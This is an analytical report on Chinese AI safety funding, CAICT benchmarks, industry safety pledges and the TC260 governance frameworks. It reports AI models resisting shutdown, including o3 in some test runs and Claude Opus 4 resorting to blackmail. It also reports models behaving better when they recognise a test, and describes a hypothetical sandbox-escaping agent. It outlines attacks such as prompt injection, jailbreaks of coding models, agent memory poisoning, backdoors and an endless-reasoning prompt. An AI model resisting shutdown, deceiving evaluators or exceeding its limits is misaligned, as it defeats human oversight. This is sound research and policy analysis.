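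The programme also limits lead investigators to one application per round, and team heads and core members to two projects at once across this programme and a related national one. A safety project would therefore use up a place that a well-known professor could otherwise give to a larger or more prestigious project on AI performance.

But outsiders cannot see which choice the office has made, so they cannot tell whether the programme funds a great deal of work on alignment and agent safety or almost none. The public notice gives neither topics nor sums, and applicants have to log in to read the full guide. The programme's Chinese title also refers to a first batch of "open projects" (公开项目), which may mean that the office assigns other work without open competition.

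### Why the safety share is hard to measure

Even a complete list of grants would not show how much China spends on AI safety. If a university receives 5 million yuan to build a medical model and has one doctoral student study how it fails on unfamiliar scans, part of the grant pays for safety research, but its title may mention only medicine. Conversely, a project with *anquan* in its title may be about censorship or network defence.

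The 15th Five-Year Plan promises to extend "lump-sum" funding, which gives scientists more freedom to decide how they spend a grant and which technical approach they take. Published budgets could then show even less about where the money went. The change is probably good for research, though, and a safety-minded scientist may well use the freedom to work on safety.

Grants are also only one source of support. A state laboratory may pay its researchers from its core budget, and a company from its revenue, without publishing a separate figure for safety. This matters because Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about one in ten of the frontier safety papers that Concordia AI counted for its *State of AI Safety in China* report of July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives this figure and the report's count of 28 key research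 groups, 20 of them at universities.

The number of AI safety papers is the best public sign that money is reaching the field. Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Single months can be misleading because researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, but the longer trend is also steep. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which uses Concordia AI's database, describes a rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50–60 by mid-2026. Given where the research groups are based, the money for salaries and computers most likely came from universities, general grants and state laboratories. The paper counts don't show how much each source contributed, or whether any official intended the money for safety.

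Private donors seem to add little funding for AI safety research. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the data do not show how much went to AI safety. Foreign charities have to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. Researchers who want a career in AI safety therefore depend heavily on established institutions and on which topics those institutions' funders will accept.

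## Trustworthy AI as defined by CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance

CAICT influences safety research mainly through companies. It publishes reports on what makes AI trustworthy, tests models against its own criteria, and runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include many of the firms CAICT tests. Since 2021, it has developed test scores for some aspects of "trustworthy" (可信, *kexin*) AI, mostly those that are easy to quantify.

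### From principle to test score

CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) began with Xi Jinping's 2018 call for secure, reliable and controllable AI and the G20's 2019 AI principles. CAICT wrote it with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com, to turn such principles into technology and products. *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021) mentions insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions among the familiar problems that the white paper started from.

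The white paper describes trustworthy AI through five properties, each of which needs a different kind of research.

| Property | Plain meaning | Research it calls for | What CAICT's later work looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable and reliable | The system works properly, even under attack, and stays within limits that people set | Robustness, defences against attack, ways to intervene | Hallucination rates; how often a model refuses harmful requests |
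| Transparent and explainable | People can find out how the system works and why it gave a result | Interpretability; ways to show what drove a decision | What developers disclose |
| Privacy protection | Personal data do not leak through training or use | Federated learning, differential privacy | Data security tests |
| Clear responsibilities | Someone identifiable answers for harm | Logs and watermarks that trace an output to its source | Safety managers and risk procedures |
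| Diversity and tolerance | The system treats different groups fairly | Detection and correction of bias | Tests on social ethics |

The two privacy techniques show what a measurable property can look like. Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patient records. Each hospital trains on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation, so that including or leaving out any one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. Engineers can choose that factor and prove that a system stays within it. No comparable guarantee exists for explainability, so CAICT's later work relies on companies disclosing descriptions of their models. These disclosures don't show whether anyone understands the models.

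The white paper also recommended more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Insurance could have helped research indirectly, because insurers need data on how often systems fail.

The 2021 white paper used "trustworthy" as its general heading and put privacy and fairness under it. CAICT's January 2026 governance report builds on that paper but uses *anquan* as its heading. CAICT's latest tests treat the "trustworthiness" of development platforms as one item within AI safety.

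### Trustworthy, safe and controllable

The three words overlap, but a system can satisfy one and fail another:

- **Trustworthy but not secure.** A hospital uses a model that is accurate and explains its diagnoses. It runs the model with Ollama, a tool for operating downloaded models. CAICT's January 2026 report warns that Ollama, when used to deploy DeepSeek, opened a network port by default without any access check. An outsider could steal data or feed the system false information.
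- **Safe in content but not trustworthy.** A chatbot refuses to write malware or discuss banned political topics, but makes up facts in one answer out of ten.
- **Controllable but not trustworthy.** The same chatbot stops at once whenever its operator tells it to. Its answers are no more accurate for that.
- **Reliable in ordinary use but not controllable.** The January 2026 report cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Someone who used it only for mathematics might never notice.

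Under the 2021 definition, a model that resists shutdown is also untrustworthy, because the first property includes being "controllable". In practice the words differ in meaning because testers measure different things, and a low hallucination rate doesn't show how a model reacts to being switched off.

### Reports, benchmarks and certificates

CAICT's reports recommend specific methods to developers. For alignment, the January 2026 report recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. It then suggests direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and a form of reinforcement learning that scores several replies to the same request and favours the better ones. A company could also use all of these standard techniques to make a model follow censorship rules more closely.

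The report also recommends confusing a model about whether it is in training, under test or in real use, so that it cannot behave well only when tested. It suggests disguising tests for hidden chemical or biological abilities as routine tasks, and monitoring a model's written reasoning along with its answers. CAICT credits these ideas to Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, OpenAI and others abroad, and the report does not present any CAICT tests that use them. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, identifies the report's four authors as coming from CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the police ministry, so foreign work on deceptive models has reached people close to Chinese regulators.

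CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a standard set of questions and tasks, through AIIA in April 2024. More than 30 organisations helped to build it. It has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text that a model reads. It originally covered legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

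The early benchmark already included some questions about AI that might turn against people. ChinAI translates two of the topics as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the US think tank IAPS, describes what seems to be the first topic as "appeals for rights". The difference matters because a model that asks for legal rights is not necessarily trying to gain power. A question-and-answer test also shows only what a model says about these topics, which may differ from what it does as an agent.

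IAPS also describes CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, which checks outputs for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". A CAICT report about the platform prominently cited computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over, but most of the checks IAPS lists concern ordinary content.

Hallucination has received much more attention. CAICT distinguishes between false statements about the world, which testers check against reliable sources, and answers that contradict the user's text or the earlier conversation. CAICT measured hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. According to ChinAI, all 15 models in one comparison exceeded 10%. These rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so they do not show how often everyday answers are false.

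A results update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, so Ding concluded that the benchmark had narrowed. He withdrew that judgement in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), after finding detailed tests of coding models that CAICT had published in July 2025.

Certificates give companies a commercial reason to take part. For the first round of 2026, CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The tests included coding models, AI smartphones, and the share of coding work that AI does on its own. A phone maker that wants a certificate has to work on whatever the phone test measures, even if its engineers consider another risk more serious.

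CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks and runs a database of AI vulnerabilities. These activities can eventually affect binding rules. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that recommendations and a pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That precedent gave companies a reason to take AIIA's next pledge seriously.

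### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed AIIA's AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names eight of them: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists Tencent. The companies promised to:

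- give resources to dedicated safety teams and manage risks throughout development;
- test models rigorously, including by red-teaming;
- strengthen data security;
- protect the software and hardware on which AI runs;
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- advance frontier safety research, especially on agents and on "embodied" AI such as robots.

Some of the pledge's wording is identical to that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul AI summit seven months earlier, so Singer thinks the pledge drew directly on them. The main difference is that companies in Seoul also committed to define thresholds for severe risks and to say what they will do if a model crosses one. AIIA's pledge has more on data and infrastructure, and it includes a specific line on open-source releases. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the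 government was trying to encourage the industry.

The omission affects research because a company that sets a threshold for help with biological weapons needs a way to test whether its model has reached it. A company that makes only a general promise to red-team can keep it by asking its model questions about insults and privacy.

The expanded version that CAICT and its partners presented in July 2025 only partly filled this gap. According to CAICT's text of the new pledge, companies should assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. The text does not mention weapons or loss of control. Companies should also red-team models before releasing or updating them, but the priorities for testing large models are general reasoning and performance in areas such as education, healthcare and finance. Companies choose their own "realistic" risk baselines.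 The other main addition was a seventh commitment, on international cooperation and public education about AI.

Some evidence suggests that CAICT and the signatories have followed through on the original pledge. CAICT asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks for dangerous capabilities and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. In July, 18 companies published 43 practices on an AIIA website, including team structures, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. By the time of CAICT's January 2026 report, 22 companies had signed the pledge.

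Eighteen companies went further than signing the pledge by disclosing 43 practices, but that is an average of about 2.4 each for a pledge with six parts. If each practice addresses one part, the average company documented fewer than half of its promises. The companies also chose what to publish. CAICT's report says that future testing, including by third parties, could ensure that the disclosures are true, which suggests that nobody had yet checked them systematically.

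### The 2025 tests of coding models

CAICT's most informative published test concerns cyber misuse. In July 2025, CAICT released results for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. The full results followed in November, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The testers built risky examples from code in real open-source projects and then added attack prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. CAICT says the resulting test set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of coding task and 13 methods of attack. The evaluation covered both ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and deliberate misuse.

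| Task | Example of misuse | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | A user describes an attack and asks for a program | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | A user asks the model to rewrite a program for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | A user asks the model to explain code that could help an attacker | Models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower |

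The models refused the more advanced attack prompts less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". "Controllable" is the name of the lowest risk grade and does not refer to whether people can stop the model.

These results are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but weaker evidence of how much the models helped real attackers. Measuring that would require knowing how often the same non-experts succeeded with a search engine alone, and whether the code worked against a defended network. In PACEbench, a more realistic test from Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, none of seven frontier models got past real defences such as web application firewalls. Both sets of results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Open-weight models may also refuse less often in practice than in tests, because users can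 remove their safeguards.

The tests point researchers to the fairly specific problem of making a coding model refuse an attacker without refusing a security engineer who sends almost the same request. A score based only on refusals would reward a model that refuses both.

CAICT's November 2025 report also includes findings on DeepSeek's R1 model. In a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. The report cites Peking University researchers who got R1 to reason without end by giving it the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree". An attacker could use this reliability fault to tie up a company's computers.

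### Why CAICT put loss of control in the lower half

Concordia AI attributes the November 2025 report to "a major state-affiliated think tank" and later names CAICT as its author. The report ranks risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology involved.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already present in current systems | None given |
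| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes human control |
| Low | Limited in scope | Not stated | Proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

CAICT argues that regulators should first deal with harms that are already happening, and that loss of control needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This is a defensible way for an agency to plan next year's inspections. It works less well as a guide to research, because a method for controlling very capable AI could take years to develop and would be needed before the danger arose.

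The ranking also counts nearly the same consideration twice. CAICT gives loss of control a lower priority because it seems unlikely in the near term and because the technology is immature, but the first is largely a result of the second. Ranking risks by severity multiplied by likelihood could give a different order. In a hypothetical case where losing control of an AI system is 10,000 times as harmful as a data leak and a thousandth as likely, its expected harm is ten times as high. CAICT gives no numbers, so its order depends on how much weight it gives to each label.

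The report divides frontier risks within models into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. Its evidence for self-awareness includes AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, which is weak evidence because computers routinely exchange data in forms that people cannot read. CAICT's own January 2026 report has better evidence. Besides the shutdown experiment, it cites a safety test in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being shut down, and research on models that behave more safely when they recognise a test. These results make it harder to treat such risks as a problem only for a distant AGI, although the situations were artificial and a model that resists a shutdown script is still far from escaping human control.

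Concordia AI was surprised that the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. The report notes that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. The January report may help explain these priorities. It describes a worldwide shift in attention from broad risks to safety problems that hold back the industry's use of AI, which CAICT, as an institute under the ministry for industrial policy, has good reason to welcome.

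### Testing the members of one's own alliance

CAICT and AIIA are hard to separate. Yu heads CAICT and is also AIIA's secretary-general. Member companies help build the benchmark that others will use to judge them. The January report acknowledges support from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and presents practices at Tencent and Alibaba as examples for the industry. Some cooperation is useful because companies know their systems best and may have to give testers access. But it also gives them a chance to influence which risks the benchmark covers and how hard the questions are.

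CAICT rated 11 of the 15 coding models as medium or high risk, so the published results do not appear to hide failures. These bad results are fairly credible because an institute close to the industry has little reason to exaggerate its members' failures. Good results and certificates deserve more caution, particularly when companies decide whether to register. However, CAICT can download and test open-weight models whether or not their developers want a certificate.

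The larger weakness is that CAICT, as ChinAI notes, withholds the names of the models in most of its reported results. In one case, the rate of harmful outputs from an unnamed "domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% under attack. Without the name, a bank choosing between Chinese models cannot tell which one to avoid, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test to see whether the developer has fixed the problem.

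MIIT has since begun a second benchmark through another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre published a notice on 13 July 2026 to recruit companies and experts as partners. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance, a criticism that presumably applies to CAICT's benchmark. The new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Under human oversight, automated tools will test models with large numbers of unusual inputs and attack prompts to look for hallucinations, data leaks and ways around safeguards.

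The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard for generative AI services, also lists 31 risks, so the centre is probably turning that list into a common test. If so, companies will get a more uniform way to show compliance, but the benchmark will add little on weapons or loss of control. The centre is also recruiting companies to help build the benchmark, so it will need a way to manage the conflict of interest when companies help design a test they will take.

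## How the TC260 frameworks classify and grade AI risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework sorts AI risks by source and, since version 2.0, also grades them by severity. TC260 has revised the categories each year as new kinds of AI appeared. The grading method works reasonably well for products with one clear use, but much less well for the general-purpose models these products run on.

### Three versions in three years

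| Version | Release | Who organised the drafting | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024, Guangzhou | TC260 | To carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025, Kunming | CNCERT-CC | A year of rapid progress in AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026, Jinan | TC260, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre | AI agents, automated cyberattacks and closer links between AI and the physical world |

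The Global AI Governance Initiative is China's diplomatic proposal for international cooperation on AI. China Daily (2024) reported that TC260 saw version 1.0 of its framework as technical guidance for AI research and use. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in version 2.0 list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

CAC gave only a general reason for the update when it announced version 2.0. Geopolitechs suggests more specific ones: large models were turning into agents, small open-source models had made it easier to enter the field, and brain-computer interfaces were getting closer.

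The preface to version 3.0 of TC260's framework describes AI moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", with longer plans and better memory. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. In version 1.0, TC260 had promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, the list also included threats to human survival and development.

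### Inherent, application and derivative risk

Version 3.0 bases each class of risk on a different way of looking at AI.

| Class | AI seen as | What the class covers | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Information technology | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment they run in | An attacker tampers with training data; poor synthetic data make a model lose information about rare cases |
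| Application | A tool for production | Misuse, abuse and malicious use | An agent with too many permissions opens files it should not see; an amateur launches a complex cyberattack by describing it in ordinary language |
| Derivative | A science that imitates and extends human intelligence | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to escape from human control | Employers need fewer workers; AI strains energy supplies |

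Both examples of derivative risk come from version 2.0. The English text of version 3.0 calls this class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, but the Chinese word (衍生) is the same.

In practice, the application class is wider than its definition and covers most harm that occurs while people are using a system, whatever the cause. For example, it includes an injury caused by a surgical robot whose model made a mistake, even though nobody misused the robot.

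An agent that breaks out of a test is harder to classify. Suppose a company tests an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that should be sealed off from the outside. The agent finds a badly configured setting, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's server to get a better score. Version 3.0 describes a nearly identical case among the inherent risks, in a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour. A few pages later, its list of application risks includes agents that attack computer systems while pursuing a legitimate task. If nobody could stop the agent, the case would also start to look like a derivative risk.

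The choice of class affects what researchers try to fix. Those who treat the break-in as an inherent risk will ask why training produced a model that ignores limits, while those who treat it as an application risk will ask why the sandbox failed and why the monitoring system missed the attack. These are all good questions, so the overlap does little harm in a checklist. In a national database of AI incidents, however, officials could count the same break-in twice.

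### Version 1.0 had two classes

Sources disagree on whether the derivative class already existed in 2024. Geopolitechs writes that version 1.0 had all three classes, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), count two.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) identifies risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". It lists 13 inherent risks and 13 application risks. The application risks come under four headings: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical.

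Geopolitechs may have attributed the structure of version 2.0 to version 1.0. As examples of derivative risk in version 1.0, it lists job losses, the electricity use of data centres, students' loss of creativity and AI that becomes self-aware. Version 1.0 discusses employment vaguely and self-awareness clearly, both under "ethical risks" in the application class. Its list of risks does not mention electricity or students' creativity.

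Version 2.0 therefore created the third class partly by moving existing material, including loss of control, which had been the last of the 13 application risks. Moving loss of control made particular sense because an AI system that seeks power over people could cause harm well beyond the product in which it first appeared.

### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 added

Three subjects received much more attention in version 2.0, although all of them had some precedent in version 1.0.

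Version 1.0 warned that flaws in a base model could pass to models built on it. Version 2.0 applied this to open-source models and added that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Version 3.0 points out that a developer cannot fix every copy of an open-weight model with one update. It also criticises closed models because their developers alone set the safety rules and outsiders find it hard to audit the models.

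On employment, version 1.0 said only that AI might change "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Version 2.0 predicted that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. It also warned that people who rely on AI could become worse at learning, research and creative work.

Version 2.0 changed the treatment of weapons less than it first appears. Version 1.0 already warned that AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 gave more detail on how this might happen, including through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. A terrorist might then get help from a model that was not trained on the dangerous material. One countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer highlight in version 2.0, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, was already in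 version 1.0.

The biggest changes in version 3.0 are three new headings for application risks:

- **Agents.** The risks concern identity and permissions, planning, the use of tools, and memory. For example, an attacker could plant a false instruction in an agent's memory that affects its work weeks later.
- **Embodied AI.** Glare can confuse a robot's sensors, a bad decision can hurt someone, and a user can become emotionally dependent on the machine. In a warehouse, one faulty robot can disrupt all the others.
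- **Shocks to cybersecurity.** AI makes attacks easier and can outpace defences that rely on fixed rules. Countries with weaker AI may also fall behind in defence.

Wen explains that agents and robots have separate headings because an agent's actions in virtual space can now affect the physical world. In the internet era, people mostly moved activity the other way, from the physical world into virtual space. This explanation fits an agent used in a power station better than a companion robot, whose risks were physical and emotional from the start.

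TC260 had already covered some of this material in a 90-page report. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identified 11 threats to agents across perception, planning, memory and action. It dealt mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. Version 3.0 uses a similar breakdown for agents, but puts perception under embodied AI.

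Version 3.0 lists agents first among the application risks, where version 1.0 began with false and harmful content. The order is weak evidence of priority, because China's binding rules have focused so heavily on political content.

### Supply cut-offs as a safety risk

The framework also lists the risk that a foreign government will cut off supplies, which seldom appears on Western AI safety lists. Western lists of severe risks usually concentrate on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and sometimes large-scale manipulation. Version 1.0 warned that "certain countries" might use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 keeps the warning and adds services, which could include online access to an AI model or computing power. TC260 names no country, but it is obviously referring to the United States, which restricts chip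 exports to China.

TC260 classifies supply cut-offs as an inherent risk, alongside faults in chips and software. The classification is odd because a cut-off results from a government's decision, and the system itself may have no fault. A cut-off can still create a safety problem, because a hospital that stops receiving security updates from a foreign supplier may be left with a system it cannot safely run or quickly replace.

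The broader policy aim is self-reliance, which is the older meaning of "controllable". A laboratory could cite the framework to support work on domestic chips or on software that runs on several brands of chip.

### How the grading works

In version 1.0, TC260 (2024) proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those that were above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or in specific industries. Version 2.0 instead graded risks by type of application, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC lists five resulting levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

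In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the three factors and tells users of the framework to match their safeguards to the level of risk. CCTV News (2026) presented this matching as one of the new version's main points in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*. Sheehan and Singer found the method in version 2.0 high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 leaves sector regulators to adapt the method to their own fields.

Until they do, an outsider can only estimate where a system would fall. Here are two invented cases:

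| Step | Hospital advice tool | Agent in a power company |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | A chatbot tells patients which department to visit and how urgent their symptoms seem | An agent looks for faults and runs commands on the computers that control the grid |
| Type of application | Health care; bad advice could delay treatment | Critical infrastructure; a wrong command could cause a blackout |
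| Level of intelligence | Answers questions but takes no action | Plans and carries out several steps without approval |
| Scale | One hospital, 300 patients a day | 12 engineers use it; 2 million customers depend on the grid |
| Plausible level | Moderate | Major |

A change in one factor can change the risk level. If a health ministry offered the same chatbot to the whole country, one systematic error could affect millions of patients, so the risk might rise to considerable or major. If the power company let its agent read data and suggest commands, but required an engineer to approve each command, the risk might fall to considerable. Grading can therefore encourage safer design, because the company gets a lower level by reducing what the agent can do alone.

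The grade for the power company's agent also depends on how a regulator defines "scale" and combines the scores. Suppose the regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5 and takes the average. The agent gets 5 for its application and 4 for its intelligence. If "scale" means the number of users, it gets 1, and the average is 3.3, which suggests a grade of "considerable". If "scale" means the number of people who depend on the result, it gets 5, and the average is 4.7, which suggests "extremely serious". A regulator who used the highest single score would choose "extremely serious" in both cases. That rule seems better for critical infrastructure, because a blackout is no less harmful when the agent has few users.

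Misuse is harder to grade with these three factors. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot how to make a pathogen more infectious is one user, outside any critical sector, and the chatbot only answers questions. This use could rate as low-risk on all three factors, although the possible harm is enormous. To grade this case correctly, a regulator would have to count dangerous knowledge as part of the "level of intelligence" or add a factor for the worst harm a system could enable.

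The method also fits general-purpose models poorly, because a developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't know the application or the scale at which the model will be used. After version 2.0, TC260 began work on a grading standard with "Artificial Intelligence Application" in its title, so the standard seems to cover finished uses. The registration threshold in version 1.0 was closer to a test of the model itself, because it referred to computing and reasoning capacity.

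Researchers can work on developing the measure that the method needs for "level of intelligence". Different testers should be able to apply it with similar results. It could be, for example, how long a task an agent can complete without help, or how often it goes beyond its permissions.

### Is the framework meant for China or for foreign readers?

If TC260 writes mainly for foreign readers, the passages on weapons and loss of control could be largely diplomacy. If it writes mainly for Chinese companies and regulators, the passages are more likely to affect what those companies and regulators test.

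There is decent evidence that the frameworks are aimed at a foreign audience. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes version 1.0 as closely tied to the Global AI Governance Initiative. All three versions have an official English text, and version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told state media that China's approach offers a practical reference for global governance and stressed help for Global South countries. Foreign analysts also look for diplomatic signals in the text. In a September 2026 briefing in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI asked what version 3.0 "tells us before Xi meets Trump".

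The evidence for a domestic audience is stronger. TC260 has released every version during China's cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) shows that the Kunming event focused on domestic concerns, with forums on government systems, personal data and compliance. Sheehan and Singer point out that China could have presented version 2.0 at the UN General Assembly a week later, but used the UN meetings to launch a different AI initiative. They also give weight to the framework's record of leading to Chinese standards, and conclude that its main audience is domestic.

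Version 3.0 supports their conclusion. It has separate safety guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, and a long appendix on managing agents. Li described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Such instructions are useful to a Chinese company but of little use to a foreign ministry.

Although the list is meant for a domestic audience, the risks on it do not necessarily get equal attention. After the launch, Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China most needed to improve its tests for contaminated training data, for hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Only the safeguard tests bear directly on whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

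## The technical measures the TC260 frameworks ask for

Each version of the framework lists risks, then technical measures and safety guidelines. The measures and guidelines also serve as a research agenda, because a company can only apply a measure once someone has developed a method that works. In version 1.0, TC260 set out 21 technical measures and 35 guidelines. Few of them specify a technique, and none sets a threshold for passing.

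According to SESEC, TC260 rearranged the guidelines in version 2.0 by stage of an AI system's life cycle and made the technical recommendations more specific. Geopolitechs overstates the change when it compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual with over 30 guidelines. Version 1.0 had about as many guidelines, and they already included two of the examples Geopolitechs picks out: the ability to go back to an earlier version of a product, and advice to users on entering sensitive data.

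Xinhua reported that version 3.0 kept the basic structure and adjusted the measures. Its table of contents shows that TC260 put the extra effort into managing agents. The appendix on that subject runs to nine pages in Chinese, while the whole chapter on technical measures has about six. Measures against derivative risks, which include loss of human control, take up about one page.

The table below lists the main directions. Most entries for version 3.0 are technical tasks implied by the problems in its list of risks.

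| Direction | Version 1.0 | In a later version but not in 1.0 | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Clear explanations of a system's structure, reasoning and outputs; a call for research | No clear addition; 2.0 keeps the measure | Needs new science |
| Robustness | Secure development; tests of resistance to interference | 2.0: adversarial training | Partly |
| Alignment training | "Effective and reliable alignment algorithms" | 3.0: models that fail to internalise safety rules | Partly |
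| Data filtering | Removal of wrong and biased data | 3.0: faulty synthetic data; tampering with an agent's memory | Partly |
| Removal of CBRN material | Exclusion of sensitive data from training | 2.0: a warning about retrieval | Partly |
| Personal data | Legal rights at every stage; checks on outputs | 3.0: information that a model has not "forgotten" | Partly |
| Content labelling | Visible and hidden labels | 2.0: watermarking by name | Yes, with gaps |
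| Supply chain and computing | Tracking and repair of flaws | 2.0: checks on third-party tools; 3.0: agents' plug-ins and skills | Mostly |
| Emergency shutdown | Emergency controls in key sectors | 2.0: kill switches | Yes, for hosted systems |
| Flaws passed on by open-weight models | A risk with no technical measure of its own | 3.0: banned acts when downloading and using open models | Partly |
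| Agent controls | Human authorisation, in general terms | 3.0: identity, permissions, planning, tools and memory | Mostly |

### Measures that companies can apply today

Content labelling is the direction closest to routine practice. People often cannot tell whether a person or a machine made a text, picture or video, so Version 1.0 proposed visible labels for users and hidden ones for computers, which would record where the content came from and how it spread. China's later mandatory labelling standard, from 2025, is far more precise about labelling than the framework.

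Version 2.0 also includes watermarking, which puts a statistical pattern into the content. For example, a text generator can divide its vocabulary into two halves at each step and slightly favour one of them. In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured halves by chance. If a detector counts 130, that is fairly strong evidence that the text carries the watermark.

However, labels work only if people cooperate. A screenshot removes the hidden data in an image file, rewriting a text weakens its watermark, and a fraudster with an open-weight model can leave out the label. Recognising unlabelled AI content is much harder. Version 1.0 calls for more research on this and gives "cognitive warfare" as the reason, so the drafters were thinking of foreign propaganda as well as fraud.

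Securing the supply chain also largely means applying known methods. A company needs an inventory of the chips, software, data and ready-made models in its system. It can then check these for known flaws, install patches and use cryptographic signatures to verify that nobody has altered a model file since its release. Version 3.0 extends the list of risky components to the skills, plug-ins and service interfaces that agents use.

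A signature proves only that a file is unchanged. It doesn't protect against a backdoor built in by the developer or by someone who tampered with the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase or image. Testers who don't know the trigger have to guess it or find traces of it inside the network, which is still a research problem for large models.

In computing security, access controls and encryption reduce the risk that someone will steal a model's weights or hijack a training run. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both warn that a security problem can spread between linked computing centres with different hardware. Engineers have less experience with preventing this than with access controls and encryption, and neither version gives a test for it.

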